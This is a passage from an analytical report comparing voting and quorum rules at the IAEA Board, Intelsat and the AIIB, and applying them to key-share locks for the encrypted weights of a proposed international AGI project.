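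The EU case also shows the risk of protecting every veto that well. Nobody designing a rule for €210 billion of frozen money would have let any one of 27 governments release it. The states ended up with that rule only because they put the money under an existing sanctions procedure. If they had been unable to change procedures, they would have had to keep bargaining for Hungary's consent every six months.

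## The IAEA Board of Governors and its uranium bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees material that states could turn into nuclear weapons, yet no member of its governing board has a veto or more than one vote. Founded in 1957, it promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It had 180 member states in 2025, and its 35-member Board of Governors makes most of its decisions. Since 2019, the Agency has also owned a store of uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. One official can release it without a vote if conditions the Board set in advance are met.

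### One vote each, and abstentions do not count

Article VI.E of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, gives each member of the Board one vote. The Board sets the budget by two-thirds of the members "present and voting" and decides nearly everything else by a simple majority of them. A quorum is two-thirds of the whole Board, or 24 of its 35 members. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, members who abstain count as not voting, and a tied proposal fails. Appointing the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, requires a two-thirds majority, as does reopening a decision less than four months old.

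The number of yes votes a motion needs therefore depends on how many members vote yes or no. If 24 attend and all of them vote, 13 can carry it. If 20 of those 24 abstain, three votes to one are enough. Members can obstruct a motion more by staying away than by abstaining, because those who abstain still count towards the attendance quorum. If twelve members were absent, the remaining 23 would be too few for the Board to vote.

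A key-share quorum needs a fixed number of shares, so the nearest equivalents to the Board's voting rules are 18-of-35, a majority of the whole Board, and 24-of-35, a two-thirds majority. If every member voted by coin toss, the Board's own rule would pass half of all motions, while a 24-of-35 quorum would be reached about one time in 49. By the same measure, the Security Council would pass one resolution in 39, even though five of its members have vetoes.

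### Why the nuclear powers accepted it

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy and insisted that no state be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Ten members of a UN commission voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, still objected to losing the veto, and the plan went no further.

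President Eisenhower's proposal of December 1953 asked much less of the great powers. They would give some uranium from their stockpiles to an international bank, which would share it out for electricity, medicine and research. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, write in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that an American outline of March 1954 suggested special voting rights for the main contributors on matters such as who received the material.

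The negotiators considered weighting votes by contribution, but their experts could not put comparable values on different kinds of nuclear material. They also considered permanent seats. The U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft from 1956, explains why they rejected the idea: more states were likely to develop large atomic programmes, a permanent member might never contribute much, and all eight governments then negotiating wanted a seat.

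The Soviet Union argued in 1954 that no state or group should have a privileged position that let it impose its will on others. A year later it asked for permanent seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council and a three-quarters majority for financial decisions, but got neither. It had also wanted security questions to go to the Security Council, and under the Statute they do, so the Soviet Union kept its veto at the stage where sanctions or force might follow.

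The nuclear powers got near-certain membership on the Board instead of a veto. The original Board had 23 seats. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elected ten members, and the outgoing Board chose the other 13, mainly for their nuclear technology or their uranium. Bechhoefer and Stein thought the five leading atomic powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada) had effectively permanent seats for as long as they kept their lead, whether or not they contributed anything. Denmark and Iran proposed taking actual contributions into account, but withdrew the proposal.

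A member with a reserved seat cannot block a decision alone. On the first Board, the 13 chosen members could have outvoted the other ten if they had all agreed. The Board now has 35 members, of whom 13 are still chosen, and those 13 would lose a simple-majority vote to the other 22. They could still prevent a vote by all staying away, because 22 members are too few for the attendance quorum.

The nuclear powers were better protected by how little the Board could take from them. Under the Statute, members decide how much material to offer, agree the terms with the Agency, and may keep the material in their own stores until the Agency calls for it. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records further reassurances that Eisenhower's advisers prepared when senators resisted the treaty in 1957: the United States could leave whenever it liked, direct its uranium to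 countries with which it had bilateral treaties, and be bound only by amendments it had ratified.

The IAEA Statute lets the Board decide how to use contributed material and denies contributors the right to choose the project. An amendment to the Statute takes effect for every member once two-thirds have accepted it. The U.S. Senate gave its consent on the understanding that the United States would leave the Agency if an amendment the Senate had rejected came into force.

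A nuclear power would thus have lost very little by being outvoted on the Board, and by Posner and Sykes's reasoning a low threshold is easy to accept in that case. The founders of a shared AI model would have less reassurance, because the weights would already be in the common store before the first vote.

The pool of uranium stayed small because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply their partners directly. Inspection became the Agency's main task, especially after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept it. The founders had designed the Board to share out fuel, but it came to judge whether governments had kept their promises.

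### Twenty-three votes on Iran

IAEA inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared, and Western officials suspected that Iran had run a secret weapons programme until 2003. The Board passed resolutions demanding cooperation in June and November 2024. On 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites too, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

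A year later the Board demanded access to Iran's sites and an account of its near-weapons-grade uranium, but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026). It made the referral on 9 September 2026, on a proposal from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reported 23 votes in favour, three against (China, Russia and Niger) and eight abstentions. One more member did not vote because it was behind with its dues.

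Those 23 votes were 88 percent of the votes cast but only 66 percent of the Board. A lock that required two-thirds of the key shares would have needed 24, so it would have stayed shut even though only three of the 35 members opposed the resolution. The table compares that vote with six earlier ones on non-compliance, referral and Iran's cooperation since 2024. Other resolutions on Iran had enough support to open such a lock, including those of November 2011 (32 votes to 2), June 2020 (25 to 2), June 2022 (30 to 2) and November 2022 (26 to 2).

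| Decision on Iran | For, against, abstaining | Yes, as share of votes cast | Yes, as share of the Board | 24-of-35 lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance, September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | 96 percent | 63 percent | Shut |
| Referral to the Council, February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | 90 percent | 77 percent | Opens |
| Call for cooperation, June 2024 | 20, 2, 12 | 91 percent | 57 percent | Shut |
| Call for cooperation, November 2024 | 19, 3, 12 | 86 percent | 54 percent | Shut |
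| Non-compliance, June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | 86 percent | 54 percent | Shut |
| Demand for information, November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | 86 percent | 54 percent | Shut |
| Referral to the Council, September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | 88 percent | 66 percent | Shut |

An 18-of-35 lock would have opened in all seven cases, though in three of them with only one share to spare. In those three, the sponsors won a lopsided majority of the votes cast but only a narrow majority of the whole Board.

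Governments might have acted differently under another rule, so the table is not a forecast. The sponsors in September 2026 needed only more yes votes than noes, so they had no reason to offer favours for a twenty-fourth yes. With a fixed threshold of 24 they would have kept lobbying, and one of the eight abstaining governments might well have voted yes, perhaps in exchange for a concession. The effect of abstaining would also have been different. A government that wants good relations with both Washington and Tehran can abstain on the Board and let others decide. If it held a key share, both capitals would know that abstaining helped Iran.

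The three members who voted no, the eight who abstained and the one in arrears could have prevented the vote by all staying out of the room, because the 23 supporters alone were one short of the attendance quorum. But that would have been an open boycott, which most of the abstaining governments presumably did not want, and the sponsors could have called another meeting within days.

### Is the majority playing politics?

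China, Russia and Iran condemned the referral in a joint statement on the day of the vote. They said it lacked a legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the Agency added that the bombing had made safe access to the sites impossible. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry attributed what the Board called non-compliance to the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The American ambassador, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, replied that the referral was necessary to show that safeguards obligations were not optional.

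The technical staff supplied the facts. On 1 September the Agency had reported that Iran still refused to engage with it and that it could not verify the condition of the sites or the material in them. The Board's role was to decide what should follow and when.

The critics have a point about timing. The Statute directs the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board waited almost fifteen months after its June 2025 finding, and more than four months in 2005–06. The governments in the majority evidently used referral, a legal duty, as a political bargaining tool.

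Russia and China are less convincing as critics of majority voting in general, because both voted for the 2006 referral under the same rule. Requiring unanimity would have let any Board member friendly to Iran block the decision, which would not have made it any more technical. The referral also had limited force, since Russia and China can veto new sanctions in the Security Council.

### The bank in Kazakhstan

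The Agency tried to design its fuel bank so that access to a valuable asset would not depend on this kind of vote. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and the same kind of plant can produce both. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, and Iran has defended its enrichment partly for this reason. A reserve that countries in good standing could rely on would weaken that argument.

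Voluntary contributions funded the bank. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments added $100 million and the Agency agreed to set up the bank. The United States gave almost $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan offered the site. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was one of the two largest donors, though it was not a state. No donor received extra votes, unlike at the IMF, where money determines votes. The donors could accept this because they were paying for a policy they wanted and did not expect to use the fuel themselves.

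Several of the developing countries that the bank was meant to help feared it would become an excuse to deny them enrichment plants, and in June 2009 they held up the Board's work on it. The resolution that created the bank, on 3 December 2010, affirmed that members kept their right to produce their own fuel. It passed with the votes of 28 members, or 80 percent of the Board, with none against, six abstaining and one absent. If each member had held one key share, those 28 would have been four more than a 24-of-35 quorum requires.

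Filling the store took nine more years. The Agency and Kazakhstan signed a host agreement in 2015, and the building opened in 2017 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the country's east. A French and a Kazakh supplier delivered the uranium in late 2019, in sixty steel cylinders. The stock of about 90 tonnes is enough for one full load of a large reactor.

### Release on conditions agreed in advance

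When the Board created the bank, it approved three conditions for supplying fuel. The country asking for fuel must have lost its supply because of exceptional circumstances and be unable to replace it on the market, from another government or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which places all its nuclear material under inspection. This condition excludes India, Israel and Pakistan. Finally, the Agency must have found no diversion of the country's declared material, and the Board must not be considering any question about the country's safeguards.

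The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and, if it does, can sell the fuel. The buyer must pay the market price in advance, so the Agency can restock, and promise not to enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the Agency's agreement. Under the Statute's ordinary procedure for supplying material, the Board considers each project separately. For the fuel bank, it approved a set of conditions and a model contract once, without knowing which countries would apply.

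Releasing fuel without a separate Board vote saves some time, mainly the time needed to gather votes, since any member can call a meeting at 72 hours' notice. A country that has lost its fuel for political reasons might never get the votes, because the supplier that cut it off would probably be a large nuclear state with a seat on the Board and many friends there. If each release needed a vote, the dispute that caused the emergency could also block the remedy, and no government would give up its own enrichment plant for such a promise. The Security Council had made a similar choice in 2002, when it replaced case-by-case approval of Iraq's purchases with a list.

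No country is known to have drawn on the bank. Its existence may have discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, or the commercial market may have worked well enough that nobody needed it. The conditions for drawing on it have not yet been tested in a dispute, and they leave several points open to argument.

The easiest dispute to foresee is over what counts as being unable to buy fuel. A country might have an offer at three times the usual price, or one from a neighbour that wants a military base in return. The Director General would have to decide whether that offer disqualifies the country, and either decision would anger someone.

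The safeguards condition is more delicate because it depends on the Board. Under the Board's rules, any member of the Agency can have an item put on the provisional agenda. A hostile government could ask for a discussion of safeguards in the country that needs fuel, and then argue that the matter was under consideration. A majority could remove the item, but the country would then have to win a vote, which the arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary. An item of this kind about Iran has been on the Board's agenda for most of two decades, so Iran would have been ineligible for most of that time, whatever had happened to its fuel supply.

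The Board could also intervene directly. The Director General works under its authority, and a majority of those voting could tell the Director General to refuse a sale or could change the conditions before the next one. But opponents of a release would have to assemble that majority, whereas under the ordinary procedure its supporters would need one. The special majority now applies to appointing the person who controls the fuel rather than to the fuel itself, since a Director General's appointment requires two-thirds of the votes cast on the Board and the approval of the General Conference.

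Other states could obstruct a sale without voting. The uranium is stored at a plant in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the Agency has made transit agreements with Russia and China to ship it out. It must then go to one of the few companies that can make it into fuel rods, and most of those are in countries that might have cut off the original supply.

In key-share terms, the Board has given the Director General a complete key, so the nominal rule for release is 1-of-1. Only law and reputation bind the Director General to the Board's conditions. This is tolerable for uranium because loading sixty cylinders onto a train is slow and easy to see, and the Board could meet before they reached the border. But someone with a complete key to a set of model weights could copy them before anyone had called a meeting. A group that wanted to use an AI model quickly in an emergency could still agree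 on conditions in advance, but it would need several officials to apply them together, or machines that released only the results of a permitted task, not the weights.

### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

Russia set up a similar reserve first. It holds 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. Russia bought the uranium and pays to store it. The Board approved the agreement in November 2009, and the reserve was ready a year later. Here too, the Director General applies conditions that the Board accepted in advance. Unlike the uranium in the IAEA bank, the Angarsk stock belongs to Russia until delivery, when ownership passes to the Agency and then to the buyer.

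Russia has promised to issue the export licences whenever the Director General asks for fuel. If it broke the promise, the Agency could only complain. In practice, Russia can therefore veto a shipment on its own, as Belgium nearly could with the money at Euroclear. Kazakhstan could also obstruct a shipment, but it would be withholding the Agency's property, and it has less to gain from a dispute over someone else's fuel.

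The Board approved Angarsk by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa were among those against. In 2026 it referred Iran by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Because the Board excludes abstentions when it calculates a majority, support was 74 percent for Angarsk and 88 percent for the Iranian referral. Under a 24-of-35 lock, both votes would have produced 23 shares, one too few to open it, because a government that abstains withholds its share just as an opponent does.

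### An amendment that silence has stopped

For most of the time since Kazakhstan agreed to host the uranium bank, it could not sit on the Board that governs the bank. States stand for election to the Board as members of one of eight regional areas, and each area decides which states to admit. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board's membership, Mayhew (2026) recounts that Kazakhstan tried for more than thirty years to join an area. The Far East group admitted it only after the 2025 General Conference, when Kazakhstan had announced that it would run against the Philippines for a seat. Twelve IAEA members still belong to no area and cannot be elected.

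States have argued about Board seats since the Agency was founded. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a Board run by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age. At the conference that adopted the Statute, a proposal to guarantee two elected seats to Africa and the Middle East failed on a 26–26 tie, with 18 abstentions. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an automatic Western majority and wanted the seats split equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states. Members enlarged the Board in 1963 and again in 1973, then argued for more than twenty years about a third enlargement.

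In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would raise the Board from 35 seats to 43, but it is still not in force. According to a sheet from the IAEA's legal office, two-thirds of all member states must accept it, so the number required rises as the Agency admits new members. By Mayhew's figures, the requirement grew from 96 acceptances in 2007 to 120 in 2025, when only 68 states had accepted. Eight of those had done so since 2017, about one a year, which is slightly slower than the requirement has grown.

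Hardly anyone campaigns against the amendment, but accepting it usually takes domestic approval, and a government with no prospect of a seat has little reason to ask its parliament for that. The General Conference counted only the votes cast, so indifference did not count against the amendment there. Acceptances are counted against the full membership, so a member that does nothing has the same effect as one that refuses. The same would be true of a holder who does not supply a key share.

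Under a second, even stricter condition, the amendment cannot take effect until the Board adopts a list that assigns every member to an area and the General Conference confirms it, each by 90 percent of those voting. If 150 states voted in the General Conference, 16 could defeat the list. The rule addressed a concern of the Arab states, which did not want Israel placed in the Middle East and South Asia group before there was peace in the region. Officially, no list exists. When Mayhew asked governments about a draft, some said its mere existence would be too sensitive, and others said there were several drafts.

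Since 2015 Iran has repeatedly criticized the Board as a self-perpetuating body in which technologically advanced states hold almost permanent seats. Britain answered that the Board was the Agency's highest policy-making body, and the United States said that the 1999 amendment was the proper way to change its composition. Iran describes the reserved seats fairly, since the outgoing Board chooses their holders. The United States is correct in law, but the amendment has been stalled for a quarter of a century.

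The amendment would not resolve the complaint in any case. It would add five reserved seats and only three elected ones, which would raise the share of members the Board itself chooses from 37 to 42 percent.

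## Intelsat's weighted votes and a proposal to copy them for AI

The IAEA's founders found no workable way to weight votes by contribution. Intelsat, which states founded in 1964 to own communications satellites together, had an easier measure in forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. Its founders used these to divide both the costs and the votes, which gave the United States about 60 percent. In January 2026 the research group Forethought proposed developing advanced AI under similar rules, with the founding states also sharing a key to the model's weights. Under the proposal, the United States could block any major decision in a vote, but six of its partners could together decrypt the weights without it.

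### The American votes plus 12.5 percent

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains Intelsat's first treaty. Each of the 19 countries on the original list had a quota, which set its share of the system's costs and ownership and its votes on the governing committee. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the traffic figures used to set the quotas included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the American mainland and places like Hawaii raised the American quota.

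When new countries joined, everyone's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers could take no more than 17 percent in total. They could therefore reduce the American share only to 83 percent of 61, or about 50.6 percent. (Forethought gives the two figures as 60.1 and 50.5 percent. The first looks like a slip, since 83 percent of 60.1 is less than half.)

A simple majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so the United States could decide it alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more, including the choice of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches. For these, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. Since the other 18 countries had only 39 percent in total, a decision needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percent from other members. If the committee had not decided within 60 days,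 the margin fell to 8.5 points for the most urgent matters, such as the type of satellite for the first global system and the contracts and launches needed to build it.

| Countries voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
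| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

At first the United States could not reach the 12.5-point margin without Europe, because Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 percent of the votes. It needed another four points, which any one of Britain, France or West Germany could supply. The 15 European members could block a decision if they all refused, but on the urgent matters they could do so for only 60 days. After that the margin fell to 8.5 points, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply together. Britain had 8.4 percent, so no single ally had enough votes to meet either margin.

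The choice of 8.5 was probably deliberate. The Europeans had insisted on bargaining as a bloc, and *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported in March 1964 that American requests for separate talks irritated them. According to Forethought, the United States had demanded that Canada, Australia and Japan join the negotiations as a counterweight.

The same formula applied to attendance, so the committee could meet only if the members present together held at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member. An American boycott could therefore stop a meeting, but a European one could not have done so at first.

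The European position was also weaker than it looked, because the margins were fixed while the quotas shrank. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent, the United States could reach the 12.5 percent margin without any European votes. Forethought says most decisions were unanimous, so the founders may have cared about these margins mainly as a guide to who had to be consulted.

If the interim rule were copied in a lock with 1,000 key shares, the United States would hold 610 and opening the lock would take 735. The 60-day rule is harder to copy because the number of shares needed can't fall by itself. A dealer could give 40 extra shares to a trusted timekeeper, who would add them after 60 days. The United States would then need 85 shares from its allies instead of 125.

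### Less control later for a quick start

The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them, a trade its officials had expected to make. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting with European governments in Rome, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, when no other participant could build or launch such satellites. It predicted that the Europeans would press for assurances about the permanent organization, and that the United States might have to give them in return for letting COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, manage the first system.

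Washington was in a hurry because the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space. Communications satellites were a part of the race that the United States was winning. William Carter, who handled the subject at the State Department, told Seavey (1985), in *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*, that he and others there had opposed a UN-style body with one vote per country. They expected it to become a debating society that went years without agreeing on anything. Carter also thought the Europeans had no practical alternative, because they could not launch satellites themselves.

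The most important decision, which satellites to use, would come early. AT&T, the American telephone company, favoured satellites at medium altitude, which cross the sky and need several expensive tracking antennas at each ground station. Satellites in a much higher orbit stay above the same spot on the Earth, so simpler stations can use them. Carter saw that poor countries could afford to take part only if the system used the higher orbit, and the American government wanted those countries in its system before they joined a Soviet one. The government therefore needed control when the members made this choice, and much less afterwards.

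The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* describes a June 1964 meeting at which American officials told a Soviet delegation that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviets complained that the vote shares were based on telephone traffic and took little account of television.

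Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the first countries signed, and covered the whole world by 1969. The members had chosen the high orbit, as the US government wanted.

The interim treaty aimed for a permanent agreement by January 1970, but the new one came into force only in February 1973. The old voting rule applied in the meantime, so delay suited the United States. The new treaty would end the United States' sole veto, but the country could have blocked it alone. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981) records that the new treaty needed acceptance from two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the quotas, and the United States still had more than half of the quotas.

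The United States accepted the treaty anyway, whereas it has kept its veto in the IMF through every reform. It had made a promise, and it already had the satellites it wanted. Intelsat had some 69 members by the time of the renegotiation, according to an interview by the COMSAT History Project, and they wanted a more international organization. The United States had set up the system largely to win such countries over, so keeping control against their wishes would have defeated much of the purpose.

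The 1973 rules based votes on actual use but capped any one member at 40 percent and shared the excess equally among the other governors. An important decision needed approval either from at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or from all but three governors, however few votes they had. With 40 percent, the United States could block the first route alone, because the others had only 60 percent, but it needed three other governors to block the second. The EU's rule on measures that fewer than four states oppose works the same way.

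With 22 governors, the second route would be a 19-of-22 key-share quorum. A dealer could add this quorum to the weighted lock by splitting the key twice, as in the EU case.

### Nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that borrows from both versions of Intelsat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop the models and agree to ban the training of frontier models outside the project.

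The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive another 10 percent. Later members, which could include China and large companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

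Forethought calls the proposal work in progress from a line of research it does not plan to continue, and expects many of the details to be wrong. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the same text, the author says they have become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. The details are still worth checking because few other proposals give enough of them to calculate who could block which decisions.

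The United States could block any major decision, since the others would have at most 48 percent of the votes. It is less clear whether it would need anyone else's votes to reach two-thirds. It would own 52 percent of the equity, but equity owned by companies would carry no votes, so its share of the votes could be higher.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Needed from others for two-thirds |
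|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52 percent | 14.7 points |
| All except 23 percent held by companies | 67.5 percent | Nothing |
| The founders' equity only | 77.6 percent | Nothing |

In the first case the other founders have 15 percent, barely more than the 14.7 points required, so a decision that no later member supported would need practically every founder's support. If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percent on sale, the United States would reach two-thirds alone. A founder could not tell from the treaty whether it was getting a veto or no influence over the weighted vote, because that would depend on who bought equity later.

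The requirement for six founders solves most of this problem, since the United States would need five partners however the equity was divided. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, if companies held enough of the equity, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

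### Six partners with the key

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, distributing parts of the decryption key among the founders, and allowing decryption only if two-thirds of them agree. It suggests Shamir's method for splitting the key but does not say how many shares each founder would get. If each of the nine founders got one, the quorum would be 6 of 9.

| Founders | Major decision by vote | 6-of-9 key |
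|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Can block | Cannot block |
| Any four founders | Can block | Can block |
| United States and any five others | Can approve if they have two-thirds of the votes | Can decrypt |
| Any six without the United States | Cannot approve | Can decrypt |

Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States. If the eight partners had equal equity, each of those 28 groups would hold 11.25 percent of the total. Later members would have votes but no key shares, so China could buy most of the equity on sale and still be unable to take part in decryption.

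Under the full proposal, the lock would rarely block a valid decision, because six founders must already have approved it. It would do so only if one of them voted yes and then withheld its share. The larger gap is that six founders could open the weights even if they had lost the vote or no vote had taken place.

Forethought says the encryption is meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example by taking over the data centres once the project had created AGI. The 6-of-9 lock does this by requiring the United States to obtain five other key shares before it can decrypt the weights. The lock would also let six partners decrypt the weights without the United States, which Forethought does not discuss.

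One can defend that power as insurance against an American withdrawal. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the United States withdrew and kept its half, the partners could continue with theirs, provided they had a copy of the encrypted file. If decryption required the American key share, the United States could shut them out of a model they had helped pay for. But nothing in the lock would stop six partners from using the same power when the United States had merely voted no, without breaking the agreement.

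The power looks more like a side effect of counting founders equally than a deliberate check. American negotiators would surely notice it. Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches on the data centres, and concedes that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". The US would probably find it harder to accept a key that let partners use the model over its objections than a switch that only let them stop it.

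The founders could make the key match their vote by giving the United States four key shares and the other eight founders one each, and requiring 9 of the 12. The United States would still need five partners, and the other eight together would be one share short. Any four of the eight could also block, as they can under the vote. This would reproduce the test for founders exactly, but not the separate count of votes by equity. It would also give up the insurance, so the founders would have to decide which danger worried them more.

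### Which rule would prevail

The treaty would govern legally, but the founders holding the key shares would initially control whether the weights were decrypted. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes to release the weights and does not mention the key, so six founders who decrypted them without a vote would be in breach. A court or the other members could object, but by then the six might have copied the weights. If the members approved a release but too few founders supplied their shares, a court judgment in favour of the majority would not decrypt the file.

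The proposed treaty could narrow the gap by requiring founders to supply their key shares after a valid vote and forbidding them to do so without one. It would also need to give someone the job of deciding which decisions are major, which Forethought's draft does not do. Under Intelsat's 1973 treaty, the chairman of the board decided whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two-thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule the chairman.

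Routine use might cause a conflict much sooner. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as letting the United States "call the shots day to day" while its partners influence a few important decisions. But running a model requires its weights in usable form. If six founders had to agree each time, the partners would have a say in daily business, which the voting rule denies them. If they agreed once and the model then ran continuously in an American data centre, the lock would do little to stop the takeover it is meant to prevent.

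### A satellite stays where it is

Intelsat's members didn't have to worry about anyone copying their satellites. They could divide the channels among themselves and measure how much each member used, which made it seem fair to base votes on use. A member could leave on three months' notice, but the satellites stayed with the others. While Intelsat's members shared limited channels, a state running its own copy of an AI model would take no capacity away from other states.

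The United States also kept control of the rockets, even though the satellites were jointly owned. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded contracts for free to build the system, but the treaty excluded launch technology. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Someone with decrypted model weights would similarly need computers to run them, but computers are easier to get than a rocket was in 1965.

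Intelsat could also keep military use separate more easily than an AI project could. In 1964 the Pentagon hoped to share a system with COMSAT, and Chayes reported that Sweden and Austria had refused to join one that was half reserved for American military needs. Armed forces later built their own classified satellites, and Intelsat remained commercial. By contrast, an AI model that can write software for a bank may also be able to plan a cyberattack. The members of Forethought's project could not easily build a separate military model, since they would have agreed not to train frontier models elsewhere.

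Finally, everyone at the 1964 talks expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could accept a poor deal because they would be stronger when they renegotiated it, and the United States could promise them more later because it valued early control most. Forethought admits that the United States may refuse such a trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. Forethought's draft treaty would still allow the permanent arrangements to be settled as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first.

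That timing would be bad for the partners. The United States depends on its allies for chips and chipmaking machines far more than it did for satellites, but withholding them gives the allies leverage only until the United States has enough. Their bargaining power is therefore greatest before the project trains its model. Partners who understood this would ask at the start for the kind of protection that Intelsat's other members didn't get until 1973. One way to provide it would be a lock that six of the partners could open.

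## Development and rescue funds founded since 2010

Forethought's project assumes that states would still accept votes weighted by contribution, as they did for Intelsat in 1964. Three funds show what governments have agreed to more recently. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in 2016, weights votes mainly by financial contribution, and China is the only member with a veto. The New Development Bank (NDB) gave equal shares to its founders, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and any four of them can make its biggest decisions. The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the eurozone's rescue fund, normally lends only if no member votes against, but in an emergency an 85 percent majority is enough.

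### China's spare percentage point

The *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015) divide 12 percent of the votes equally among members, give each founding member 600 extra votes, and allocate the rest according to shares in the bank's capital. An ordinary loan needs a majority of the votes cast. The most important decisions, such as raising the capital, electing or removing the president, and changing the size of the board, need the support of two-thirds of the governors (one per member), who must together hold three-quarters of all votes.

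AIIB's *Condensed Financial Statements (Unaudited) for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) list 106 members with 976,322 shares. China has 297,804 of them, or 30.5 percent. The equal votes and the founders' votes reduce its voting share to about 26.1 percent, which is still enough for a sole veto, because the other 105 members have only 73.9 percent between them. (The Week's *China's former Vice Finance Minister Zou Jiayi is AIIB's new President* (2025) gives the bank's own figure as 26.54 percent. The gap probably reflects members that have lost votes by falling behind on their payments.)

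Without China, it takes at least six members to block a decision by voting weight. India, Russia, Germany, South Korea, Australia and France could do it with 27.3 percent of the votes. Any 36 governors could also block a decision by number, however few votes they had.

For much of 2015 it was unclear whether China would get this veto. According to the Stimson Center, China first planned a bank for Asian members, and on 6 March its finance minister was still saying that applications from outside the region would have to wait. Britain applied six days later, and Germany, France and Italy followed despite American scepticism. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Chinese negotiators had won the Europeans over by offering to forgo a veto, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing gave up veto power at infrastructure bank to woo US allies*.

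Chinese officials responded ambiguously. Dawn's *China denies seeking veto power in new bank* reported that a senior finance official said China had not sought a veto. A foreign ministry spokeswoman told reporters that every member's stake would shrink as more countries joined, which The Korea Herald took as an implicit admission that the offer was real. But when the members signed the treaty in June, China had 26.06 percent of the votes. The vice finance minister, Shi Yaobin, called this a "natural result", according to AJOT's *China to hold some veto powers in new Asian bank*.

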